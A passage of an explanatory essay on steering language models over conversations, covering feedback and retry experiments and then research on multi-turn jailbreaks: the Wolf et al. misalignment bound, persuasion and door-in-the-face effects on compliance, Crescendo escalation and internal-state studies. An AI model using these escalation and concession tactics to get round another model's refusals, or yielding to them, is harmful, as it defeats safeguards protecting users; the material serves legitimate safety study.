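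Comparisons therefore need to give each side the same number of calls. If a test of adaptive against scripted attackers gives one side more, it partly measures the difference in budget. Calls are still an imperfect unit, because the second call of a conversation makes the model process the first exchange again and so takes more computation than a fresh single prompt of the same length.

### Retrying already uses feedback

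Retrying uses one bit of feedback per attempt, success or failure, even though the controller sends the same prompt every time. The 94% figure is for a controller that checks each reply and stops when one succeeds. If the prompt runs eight times and nobody can tell the good replies from the bad, the user has to pick one at random, and the chance that it is good is still 30%.

Ha and colleagues' best-of-three scores depend on the same kind of help from the judge. How realistic this is depends on the task. A user can count the lines of a fourteen-line poem but may have no way to recognise a correct medical answer. When users can't recognise a correct answer, retries are worth much less than the formula suggests.

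In the worked example, the type of the first reply is also just one bit. It is more valuable than the success bit because the controller receives it before choosing the follow-up. With a script, a bad choice becomes apparent only after both calls have been made.

Some interfaces let users return to an earlier point in a chat, which narrows the difference. The controller can send the opening message, try follow-up a, and if that fails, go back to the first reply and try follow-up b. Whatever the type, both follow-ups fail only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. So a controller that recognises success but never reads the first reply succeeds 91% of the time with at most three calls. A controller that reads the first reply does about as well with two calls.

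### When the type is fixed but unknown

So far each fresh chat has drawn a new type. Now suppose the type is fixed for each target model. Half of all models always give type A first replies, the other half always give type B, and the controller doesn't know which kind it is steering. The follow-ups work as before.

A single run of the script with follow-up a succeeds 90% of the time on type A models and 10% of the time on type B models, so the average across models is still 50%. Repeating the script now helps much less. Two runs succeed 99% of the time on type A models and 19% on type B models, for an average of 59% instead of 75%. Four runs average 67% instead of 94%. Getting above 90% on a type B model would take 22 runs, or 44 calls.

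Every one of these models has a script that works well. On a type B model, the script with follow-up b succeeds 90% of the time, the same as the adaptive controller. But the controller doesn't know beforehand which script to send, so reading the first reply is still worth 40 points, even though that reply isn't random here.

Open-loop control is therefore guaranteed to be as good as closed-loop control only when the system is known as well as deterministic. In Wordle, for example, players have six guesses at a hidden word. The word doesn't change and the game marks every guess by a fixed rule, so nothing is random once play begins. But a player who wrote down all six guesses beforehand would still usually lose, because they wouldn't know the word and couldn't use the marks to narrow it down.

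Control theorists handle such ignorance by giving the controller a belief, meaning a probability for each thing the system might be. Atanasov shows that a problem with hidden states is equivalent to an ordinary one in which the belief itself is the state, and each observation updates it by Bayes' rule. In the example, the controller begins with a belief of 50% that the model is type B. If follow-up a fails, the belief rises to

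(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Sending the same script again would now succeed only 18% of the time, while switching to the other script would succeed 82% of the time. A controller that switches after a failure reaches 91% in four calls without having to look at the first reply, compared with 59% for one that repeats the same script. Both controllers reached 75% when each chat drew a new type. When the type is unknown, retries are a fair baseline only if they vary the script. An experiment that resends one fixed script many times can make scripts look far weaker than they are.

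The controller may also want to choose messages for what they reveal. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems*, separate two effects of uncertainty on the best policy. The controller holds back because it can't trust its estimates (caution), and it experiments to improve them (probing). An opening message that brings the user no closer to the goal can still be worth a model call if the reply shows which follow-up will work.

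If a model's type is fixed, the controller can also use what it learned in later chats. After identifying a model as type B, it can send the matching script for the next hundred requests and succeed 90% of the time without reading the first reply. If each chat draws a new type, the controller has to read the first reply every time. A fair comparison should count the calls used to find a script as well as those used to run it, and spread the search calls over the number of times the script is used.

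## Correcting a model over several turns on ordinary tasks

The worked examples assume that a correction has a known chance of working. With a real model, that chance has to be measured, which is easiest on harmless tasks with exact targets. If a user asks for 120 words and a program counts 131, the user knows the response is 11 words too long and can ask the model to cut that many.

### Five turns towards a set formality

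Cheng and colleagues requested the story at 25.65% formality as part of a larger experiment with three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The controller started from many different conversation openings unrelated to formality and asked for stories at formality levels drawn at random between 0% and 100%. Each dialogue lasted up to five turns, and the model received a template correction after each miss.

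Cheng and colleagues counted a score as controllable if the dialogues could reach it from at least 90% of the openings. When the first message was a bare request, none of the three models was controllable over the whole scale by the fifth turn, and all leaned towards formal writing. The range of controllable scores grew over the turns, so the corrections had some effect. When the first message also included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were controllable over the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B was not.

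For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, examples mattered more than feedback. One request with five examples covered more of the scale than a request without examples followed by corrections up to the fifth turn, and it used one call to the model instead of five. For SmolLM3-3B, the corrections covered more of the scale than the examples did.

The replies also overshot, so a story that had been too informal could come back much too formal, even though each correction included both the requested and the measured score. This makes "controllable" a weaker property than it sounds, because a score counts as reached no matter which request produced it. If a request for 0.3 produces a story at 0.8, then 0.8 joins the reachable set. Large overshoots can therefore widen the set while giving users less of what they asked for.

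For this reason, Cheng and colleagues also measured how far the results were from the requests. With examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09, just inside the accepted margin of 0.1. They then gave requests without examples to Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models covered more of the scale, but even the largest missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality.

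The statistical guarantee behind these results extends the sampling bound for a single opening. The experimenter repeats the sampling for k openings and keeps only the scores that all of them reached. The number of openings must satisfy

k ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − α)

where α is the share of openings that may fail to reach a score, ε limits the error in the final set, and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample of openings. With α = 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, 57 openings are enough. However, all 57 estimates have to be right at once, so each needs more than the 528 dialogues that suffice for a single opening. An overall confidence of 90% takes about 920 dialogues per opening, or more than 52,000 in total.

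The guarantee covers only one way of steering. A template set each correction from the request and the last score, so dialogues with the same opening differed only in the number first requested. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompts produce stories at both ends of the scale. The failures with bare requests therefore show that this controller didn't reach certain outputs, not that the models couldn't write them.

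### Exact error reports and eight revisions

A formality target of 0.25 may be unclear to a model, which also can't see how the scoring model assigns scores. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed both difficulties by using targets that a simple program can check. One set of tasks required an exact word count and certain words or phrases. A second required certain words, sometimes in a given position or at the end of a given sentence. The third required a set number of sentences and also forbade certain words or limited sentence length.

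Each set had 480 cases, and 19 models attempted all of them. After every failed draft, the program listed all the remaining errors. The model could revise up to eight times, and the run stopped at the first draft with no errors.

Averaged over the three sets, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The exact-length tasks show the effect of revision best, because hardly any first drafts succeeded:

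| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 | Nine fresh tries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% | 27% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2% |

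Jiang and colleagues didn't test fresh tries, so the last column applies the retry formula to the first-draft rate. It assumes nine tries, which use as many calls as a first draft and eight revisions. The result is an upper limit because retries help less when some cases are harder than others.

For the two strongest models, revision did far better than luck with nine fresh prompts could explain. For Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 1.7B, it's not clear that the error reports helped, since blind retrying might have done equally well. The title *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* is fair for most of the 19 models, but exact feedback came very close to giving control over GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

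A single prompt could also have produced suitable texts. Jiang and colleagues took the word counts from texts that people had written, and each of the other tasks came with a human-written answer that met all the requirements. A user who had such a text could ask the model to copy it, which is the trivial case again. The conversations were valuable because they let a user who didn't have a suitable text find one.

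#### The same draft, different revisers

To test whether some models did better only because their first drafts were closer to the target, Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts for 240 exact-length cases. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of cases when it started from GLM-4 9B's drafts, while GLM-4 9B succeeded in only 8.3% with those same drafts. Llama was ahead by at least 42 percentage points in all six such comparisons. It also did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

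In each comparison, both models had the same draft, target and kind of error report, so the gap must come from how they revise. Jiang and colleagues examined this by keeping a draft fixed and varying only the number of words to add or remove. When they asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for anything from ten words fewer to twenty words more, its median change was zero. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked to cut and add too few when asked to expand. Larger models in the Qwen3 family weren't consistently more accurate.

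These tendencies were stable, and the curve relating requested to actual changes was very similar across two sets of texts. A controller could therefore learn that a certain model adds only half of what is requested, and request twice as much. The error reports in the main experiment always gave the true difference, so the low scores may be partly due to the controller not adjusting to the model it was steering.

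#### Getting stuck

In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 84.8% of failures on exact length, 78.7% on required words and 90.2% on the combined constraints. In roughly half to 70% of failures, depending on the task, the last three drafts were all the same, although the program had reported the same errors each time.

Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were also much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for the size of the remaining error and other differences. When they continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them Llama 3.1 8B runs.

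Models may repeat earlier drafts because those drafts are still in the context. Jiang and colleagues tested this by deleting the earlier dialogue from runs that had begun to repeat, while keeping the task, the current draft and its error report. On exact-length tasks, this made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft at the next step, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. But the final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%.

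The results were less consistent on the other tasks. Across nine combinations of model and task, deleting the history changed the chance of a new draft by anything from −61 to +36 points. In eight of the nine, the change in final success was between −1.4 and +6.2 points. (The ninth had only 11 runs.)

The shortened context is close to what a user would create by opening a new chat and pasting in the task, the latest draft and the list of errors as a single prompt. For these models, doing that would probably have worked about as well as continuing the old chat, and sometimes slightly better.

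### Information or another attempt

Every revision in these experiments gave the model both a report of its errors and another chance to answer. Ye and Yin (2026) separated the two in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, where the model translated English requirements into signal temporal logic. Engineers use this formal language to state how a system must behave over time, so that software can check whether it does.

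One requirement was that a projector blind stay closed for the next five minutes. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote a formula that required the blind to be closed only at some moment in those five minutes. Another part of the system translated the formula back into English without access to the original requirement. This translation made the mistake easy to spot, and the model produced the right formula after one correction. Users can check and correct formulas without knowing any logic.

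In the main test, with 500 requirements and up to ten rounds, an automated judge stood in for the user. To find out whether its corrections mattered, Ye and Yin replaced them with a message that only told the model its formula was wrong and asked it to try again:

| Model | One attempt | Bare "try again" | Specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 17.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
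| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 89.9% | 99.5% |

Specific corrections beat bare retries by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points. The single-attempt figures come from the main test and the others from a separate subset, so small differences between them mean little. Still, bare retries hardly improved on a single attempt, which suggests that nearly all the benefit came from the information in the corrections.

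The comparison is less decisive about retries in fresh chats. The bare retries kept the conversation history, and models often repeat a failed answer that is already in their context, so independent attempts might have done better.

Some of the corrections also contained information that belonged in the original request. In 43 of the 500 requirements in the main test, the English text left out something the formula needed, such as a threshold or a time limit. The model could not reliably recover this missing information by retrying, but a complete first message would have made the correction unnecessary. These cases make up 8.6% of the test, and the strongest models gained only about 10 points from the whole process, so much of their gain could come from filling gaps in the request rather than fixing mistakes in the translation.

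Feedback helped little when the model couldn't act on it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved only from 6.8% to 7.8% despite receiving more than eight corrections per requirement. In one case, the user wanted a fan to run for 240 seconds, but for ten rounds the model returned a formula with no time limit.

The check on each reply also has to be reliable. Experts confirmed 629 of 634 formulas that the automated judge had accepted. When Ye and Yin added false acceptances at a rate of 10%, the loop stopped early on wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B then appeared to succeed on 92.0% of requirements, but its true accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%.

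People could steer the system too. In a study with 40 requirements, participants accepted a formula from Qwen3.8-27B every time, after an average of 0.3 corrections. They judged only the English version of each formula, so their acceptance doesn't prove that the formula was right.

### The same instructions, whole or in pieces

In all of these tests, the user could point out what was wrong with a reply. In many real conversations, the user instead starts with a vague request and adds the details over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether models do as well in these conversations as when they are given the complete request at once.

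Researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. They split each instruction into short pieces. For instance, a mathematics problem about making snowballs became an opening question about how long the work would take, followed by separate messages saying how fast the snowballs were made, how many were needed and how fast they melted.

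Fifteen models received each instruction in three forms:

- whole, in its original wording
- merged, with all the pieces listed in a single message
- spread out, with at most one new piece per turn

For the spread-out form, another language model played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or no pieces were left.

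The merged form puts all the pieces in a single prompt, which separates the effect of splitting an instruction from the effect of spreading it over several turns. Splitting changes the wording and may lose a detail, and either could lower scores even in a single prompt. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance with merged prompts but lost an average of 39% when the pieces were spread out, so almost all of the loss came from the conversation itself.

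Models did worse when the task was spread over a conversation, even though the scoring favored that form. A model could answer at several points and needed to be right only once, while a single prompt allowed one answer.

Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times in each form to separate a model's best performance from its reliability. They measured best performance as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading an instruction over several turns reduced best performance by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability, so that a good run and a bad run of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

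The models could therefore still produce good answers most of the time, but they did so much less consistently. Even with random sampling turned off by setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap between good and bad runs was around 30 points, compared with 3 to 7 points when the model received the whole instruction at once.

The number of pieces made little difference. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both models became unreliable even when an instruction came in only two parts. Laban and Hayashi trace the problem largely to premature answers. A model that lacks a detail tends to guess it, give a full solution and then build on that solution after the user supplies the real detail.

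They also tried adding a final message that repeated all the pieces. This repair gives the model everything it would have had in the merged prompt, but leaves the earlier conversation in the context:

| Form of the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| Merged | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Spread out | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Spread out, then repeated in full at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
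| Spread out, with all earlier pieces repeated each turn | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The full repetition helped, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the merged prompt, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The repetition put all the information in one message, so the earlier exchange must have lowered the scores.

These experiments show that models do worse when they receive information gradually, but they provide little evidence about how much feedback helps. The simulated user read the replies to choose which piece of the instruction to reveal next, but its job didn't include identifying the model's mistakes. It was more like a flexible script than like the program that told GPT-5.6 Sol how many words to cut.

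### Newer models and retraining

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost just 10 to 20%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a similar pattern in eight models, using 414 of the same kind of split instructions. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the original task came in one message and 55.4% when it came over several turns. The results for two recent models show how much depends on the task:

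| Task | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Mathematics | 95.2% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| Tool calls | 95.2% | 51.0% | 86.5% | 41.4% |
| Database queries | 94.4% | 42.1% | 94.4% | 43.0% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may explain the good results on code. If so, the benefit hasn't extended to database queries, which are also a kind of programming.

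Accuracy also fell when the user said more than necessary. Adding two messages that clarified a requirement without changing it lowered average accuracy by another 4.4 points. On code, where the clarifications were about the function's name, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 88% to 58%. When the user instead suggested a change and then rejected it, average accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the plain conversation. Four such rejected suggestions in a row lowered accuracy by about 21 points in a test of four models.

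Part of this problem occurs even in a single turn. When one message contained both the suggestion and its rejection, accuracy fell by 7.5 points. In about 60% of the new errors that followed a rejected suggestion in conversation, the final answer included the rejected content. Anything a user mentions can apparently affect the answer, even if the user has withdrawn it, and a long conversation gives the user more opportunities to mention things.

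Training can remove much of the loss that comes from spreading an instruction over several turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, retrained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail instead of guessing. Then they used each model as its own teacher. They gave one copy the whole problem in a single message and trained a second copy, which received the problem over several turns, to match the first copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer.

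On the mathematics problems, the training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap between multi-turn and merged-prompt scores. Llama-3.1-8B's multi-turn score rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching its 71.5% with merged prompts before the training. Phi-4's rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% for merged prompts. With a little extra training, the models also improved greatly on database queries and tool calls.

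The teacher copy had no knowledge that the student lacked, so these models must already have had most of the ability they needed. Instructions alone couldn't bring out that ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec tried four methods that left the model unchanged, including telling it to wait until it had all the information, and they produced small gains or made the results worse.

The method lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, by 7.6 points on merged prompts. The simulated users were cooperative and never changed their goals, and the test set had only about 100 problems. The method hasn't been shown to work on the largest commercial models, which still had a large gap in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

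### When another turn helps

The strongest models could correct the length of a text almost perfectly over eight revisions, while models of the same generation lost half their accuracy on database queries over a few turns. The tests differed in their models and tasks, but also in what the user's messages contained. In the revision tests, the model had the complete task from the beginning, and each message described a fault in the draft the model had just written. In the tests that spread the task over several turns, the model began without information it needed and often answered anyway.

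Another turn is most useful when the reply reveals something the user couldn't have put in the first message. For example, a user can't know that a draft will be eleven words too long until the model writes it, or notice some misreadings until the system translates a formula back into English. A specific correction helps much more than a request to try again, provided that the model can act on it. If the model returns the same draft twice, a third identical correction will probably fail, and the user should change the request or the model.

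One complete prompt is better when the user already has all the details. By giving them one at a time, the user learns nothing new about the model and gives it several chances to commit to a wrong guess. Examples belong in the first message for the same reason. For two of the three models in the formality experiment, examples worked better in one turn than corrections did in five.

Often a user knows only some of the details at the start and works out the rest by reading drafts. The results for GPT-4o suggest using the conversation to work out what to ask for, then putting it all in one message in a fresh chat. GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.9% with a merged prompt, against 76.6% when the same information came at the end of a long exchange. The user is then searching across separate chats, and the new chat doesn't contain the failed attempts. If the latest draft is nearly right, the user can paste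 it into the new prompt with the remaining corrections.

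## How the model's own replies change what comes next

A chat soon contains more of the model's text than the user's, and the model's text affects every later reply. In the revision tests this often hurt the user, because models copied their own failed drafts. It might help in other tasks, since a model that has already written half of something may be more likely to write the rest.

### A model as a mixture of two sources

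Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, developed a theory in which a model's replies work against a user who is trying to make it misbehave. They score the behavior in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

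Here α is the weight of P₋ before the model has received any text. Safety training may make α tiny, but the theory assumes that it never reaches zero. The weights change as the context grows. After a context s, the odds that the next sentence comes from P₋ are

odds(s) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The context is evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule, any text that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ shifts the odds towards P₋.

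Wolf and colleagues assume that text drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β per sentence on average. It follows that some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, where γ is a negative number that the expected score of P₋ never exceeds. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behavior a thousand times rarer adds only log(1000)/β sentences. With their estimates of β for Llama models, which run from 5 to 20, that is less than one and a half sentences. The same reasoning covers a product that samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, which adds log(n)/β. A protective system prompt adds a length roughly proportional to its own.

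One can split any distribution into two parts like this, but the theory also makes a stronger assumption, that the parts stay distinguishable at a steady rate however long the text becomes. Nobody can separate a real model into P₋ and P₊, so Wolf and colleagues used retrained models as stand-ins to estimate the constants. In a test of agreeableness on Llama 2 13B chat, the behavior changed after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts.

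### The conversation theorem

Now suppose that the user spreads the attempt over a conversation in which the model gives n replies, a₁ to aₙ. The proof follows the log odds from message to message:

1. The user's first message contains text typical of P₋, and each sentence raises the log odds by at least β.
2. The odds still favor P₊, so the first reply most likely comes from P₊. It might be a refusal.
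3. The reply joins the context, where each of its sentences lowers the log odds by up to β′ on average.
4. The next message has to make up that loss before it can gain any ground.

Adding up the steps gives a total length for the user's messages q₁, q₂, … that is enough to misalign the model:

Σ|qᵢ| = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + Σ[ (β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ) ] + n

The first term is the length required for a single prompt, and the remaining terms are the extra length required because of the model's replies. The constant σ measures how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence, and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky run. For agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 20, β′ at 30 and σ/β at 0.35. With those values, δ = 0.1 and five replies of ten sentences each, the replies add about 119 sentences to the few required for a single prompt.

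These lengths are sufficient, but shorter ones may also work. The theorem therefore shows that the guarantee gets weaker in conversation, but it doesn't show that conversations need more text. It also counts every reply against the user, as if it came from P₊. Once the odds have shifted, the replies would come from P₋ and move the odds in the same direction as the user's messages.

### The concession hypothesis

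In the foot-in-the-door technique, which Freedman and Fraser studied in 1966, people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. If language models behave similarly, each small concession makes the next more likely, so the model's own replies help the controller steer it. Some evidence supports this. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a study by Meincke and colleagues (2026) in which seven persuasion principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. The most effective was commitment, in which the user first gets the model to agree to something smaller.

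In both accounts, a model tends to continue as it began, but the early replies differ. In the proof by Wolf and colleagues, each user message ends with a badly behaved sentence, so the model has something to resist from the start, and its resistance is evidence for P₊. In the concession hypothesis, the user starts with requests that the model will grant. The model's answers raise the odds of further bad behavior if they are slightly more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and leave the odds unchanged if they are equally probable under both.

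The mixture model itself doesn't favor either side on average. Let w be the weight of P₋ after context s. If the model samples its reply a from its own probabilities, the expected weight after the reply is

Σₐ P(a | s) × w × P₋(a | s) / P(a | s) = w × Σₐ P₋(a | s) = w

The model's replies leave the expected weight of P₋ unchanged, but the actual weight rises or falls depending on the reply. Suppose that w is 10%, and that P₋ makes a concession 95% of the time and P₊ 5% of the time. The model then concedes 14% of the time, which helps this user a lot by raising the weight of P₋ to 68%. The other 86% of the time it refuses, which hinders the user a little by lowering the weight to 0.6%.

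A script would continue after the refusal, with almost no chance of getting a concession. A controller that reads the refusal can open a new chat, where the weight is back at 10%, and would need about seven attempts on average to succeed. With greedy decoding, the model would refuse every time, so the controller would have to change its message. The model's replies make feedback more valuable even if they are neutral on average.

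An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by keeping the final request fixed and varying only what comes before it. If the model complies more often after granting a small request than in a fresh chat, that supports the concession hypothesis. If it complies less often, its cooperative replies must count as evidence for good behavior.

### One request after different openings

Jordan ran an experiment of this kind on nine commercial models. Each of the 60 final requests asked for an opinion about which institution in some class deserved a certain criticism. The model received the request in a fresh chat, after answering a neutral factual question on the same topic, or after receiving a larger version of the request that Jordan designed to be refused. Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if two judge models agreed that it complied.

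| Model | Fresh chat | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
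| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Answering a harmless question first made all nine models less compliant, by 17.8 percentage points in a pooled estimate. This counts against the broadest form of the concession hypothesis, in which any cooperation leads to more. It fits the mixture model if a careful factual answer is evidence for the well-behaved source. But models don't tend to withhold neutral facts, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a series of real concessions.

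Refusals had no consistent effect. Four of the Claude models complied 14 to 37 points more often after refusing a larger request than in a fresh chat, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 16 to 23 points less often. Because a larger request also makes the next one look modest, Jordan added a condition in which the model first refused a request on an unrelated topic. All nine models complied less often in that condition than after the related request. Asking for less of the same thing therefore seems to increase compliance on all nine, but the effect of having just refused depends on the model.

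The effect also depends on the request. Jordan tried the same sequence on requests from public benchmarks that six of the models had sometimes refused. Many were requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Claude Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant.

Other studies have found that refusals persist. Jordan cites work by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the first reply was a refusal. That comparison is observational, and the requests a model refuses immediately are probably ones it would have kept refusing anyway.

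In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) put questions from safety benchmarks to three open models in long conversations and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. On one benchmark, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply. If each reply depended on earlier replies only through the most recent one, this 57-point gap would shrink to 57% of its size with each further turn, and a refusal five turns back would change the chance of another by only about 6 points.

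Some of that gap probably comes from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so even a model that judged each one in isolation would tend to refuse several in a row. The persistence weakened when they shuffled the questions. This could mean, as they argue, that carryover needs a coherent topic, but shuffling would also separate similar questions. Sycophancy and factual errors persisted much less than refusals.

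### What the model's internal states show

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for the effect of earlier turns. They studied five successful Crescendo attacks, in which the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. The targets were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it with circuit breakers, which is extra training that disrupts harmful output.

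Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. A classifier labelled the model's internal state at each token of the reply as harmful or benign. It labelled fewer tokens harmful when the context included earlier turns, and the number usually dropped sharply with the first turn added. When the researchers replaced the whole history with a direct request for the same content, the classifier labelled many more tokens harmful.

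They also tested whether the model's own replies were responsible. Hiding those replies from the model made its final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more. Putting the entire history into one user message gave almost the same results as the real conversation, so labelling the earlier replies as the model's own made little difference for these models. This supports the argument that a pasted transcript can replace a conversation.

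The results don't prove that a model "thinks" the conversation is harmless, because they come from only five conversations and the classifier was trained on single-turn examples. It was over 99% accurate on those examples, but it may have responded to some other difference between single-turn and multi-turn text.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found what looks like the opposite. They ran three kinds of multi-turn attack on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a harmfulness direction, which is the average difference between its internal states for harmful and benign requests. As the attacks progressed, the states for harmful and benign requests became easier to tell apart along this direction. The separation was clearest when the model received the full conversation, and it generally weakened when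 the history was missing or compressed into one message.

The two studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the tokens of the reply with a classifier trained on single turns. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, and their best direction came from the final turns of multi-turn attacks. Both results could be correct if escalation makes a conversation look less like harmful single prompts but leaves other signs of harm. Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harmfulness direction had little in common with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Apparently, a model's internal states can indicate that a request is harmful without causing the model to refuse it.

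These results are also correlational, and a history effect is not the only possible explanation. The attacker's later messages tend to be more explicit, so they would be easier to classify even without a history effect. The same programs generated the harmful and benign conversations, but only the harmful ones were attacks, so the direction may partly capture the style of an attack. It worked best on the kind of attack it was derived from.

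### Position on the Assistant Axis

Harmful requests are one case of the wider question of whether a conversation can gradually move a model away from its normal character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded each model's internal states while it played up to 275 characters and while it answered as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's average internal state when answering as itself and its average across the characters. A model's position on this axis shows how close its reply is to the default assistant.

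Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

Lu and colleagues used 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the model's reply to each one. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position.

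This is plausible, but their regressions didn't quite test it. They used only the message as a predictor, so they don't show how well the earlier position would have worked as one. The latest message also carries information about the past, because someone who has been discussing machine consciousness for ten turns will probably send an eleventh message about it. The 10% figure is better evidence. If each message pushed the model a little further from wherever it was, the message should predict the movement well, and it doesn't. A regression on both the message and the previous position would show how much the past adds.

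In one of their case studies, a user gave Qwen an unethical role at the start, and its position moved far from the assistant end. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the normal range. These questions helped, because Qwen then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns, while before it had consistently answered such questions. But without a role prompt, the three models gave harmful answers to direct questions at most 4.5% of the time. The opening message was still in the context and apparently still affected Qwen's answers, even though its position looked normal.

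In a larger test, each model first answered an unrelated question in one of 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The first reply's position correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining a modest 15% to 27% of the variation. The instruction to play the role stayed in the context, so the correlation doesn't reflect only the effect of the model's earlier reply.

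#### Capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift directly, with a method they call activation capping. At certain layers, the software changes the internal state h at every token:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

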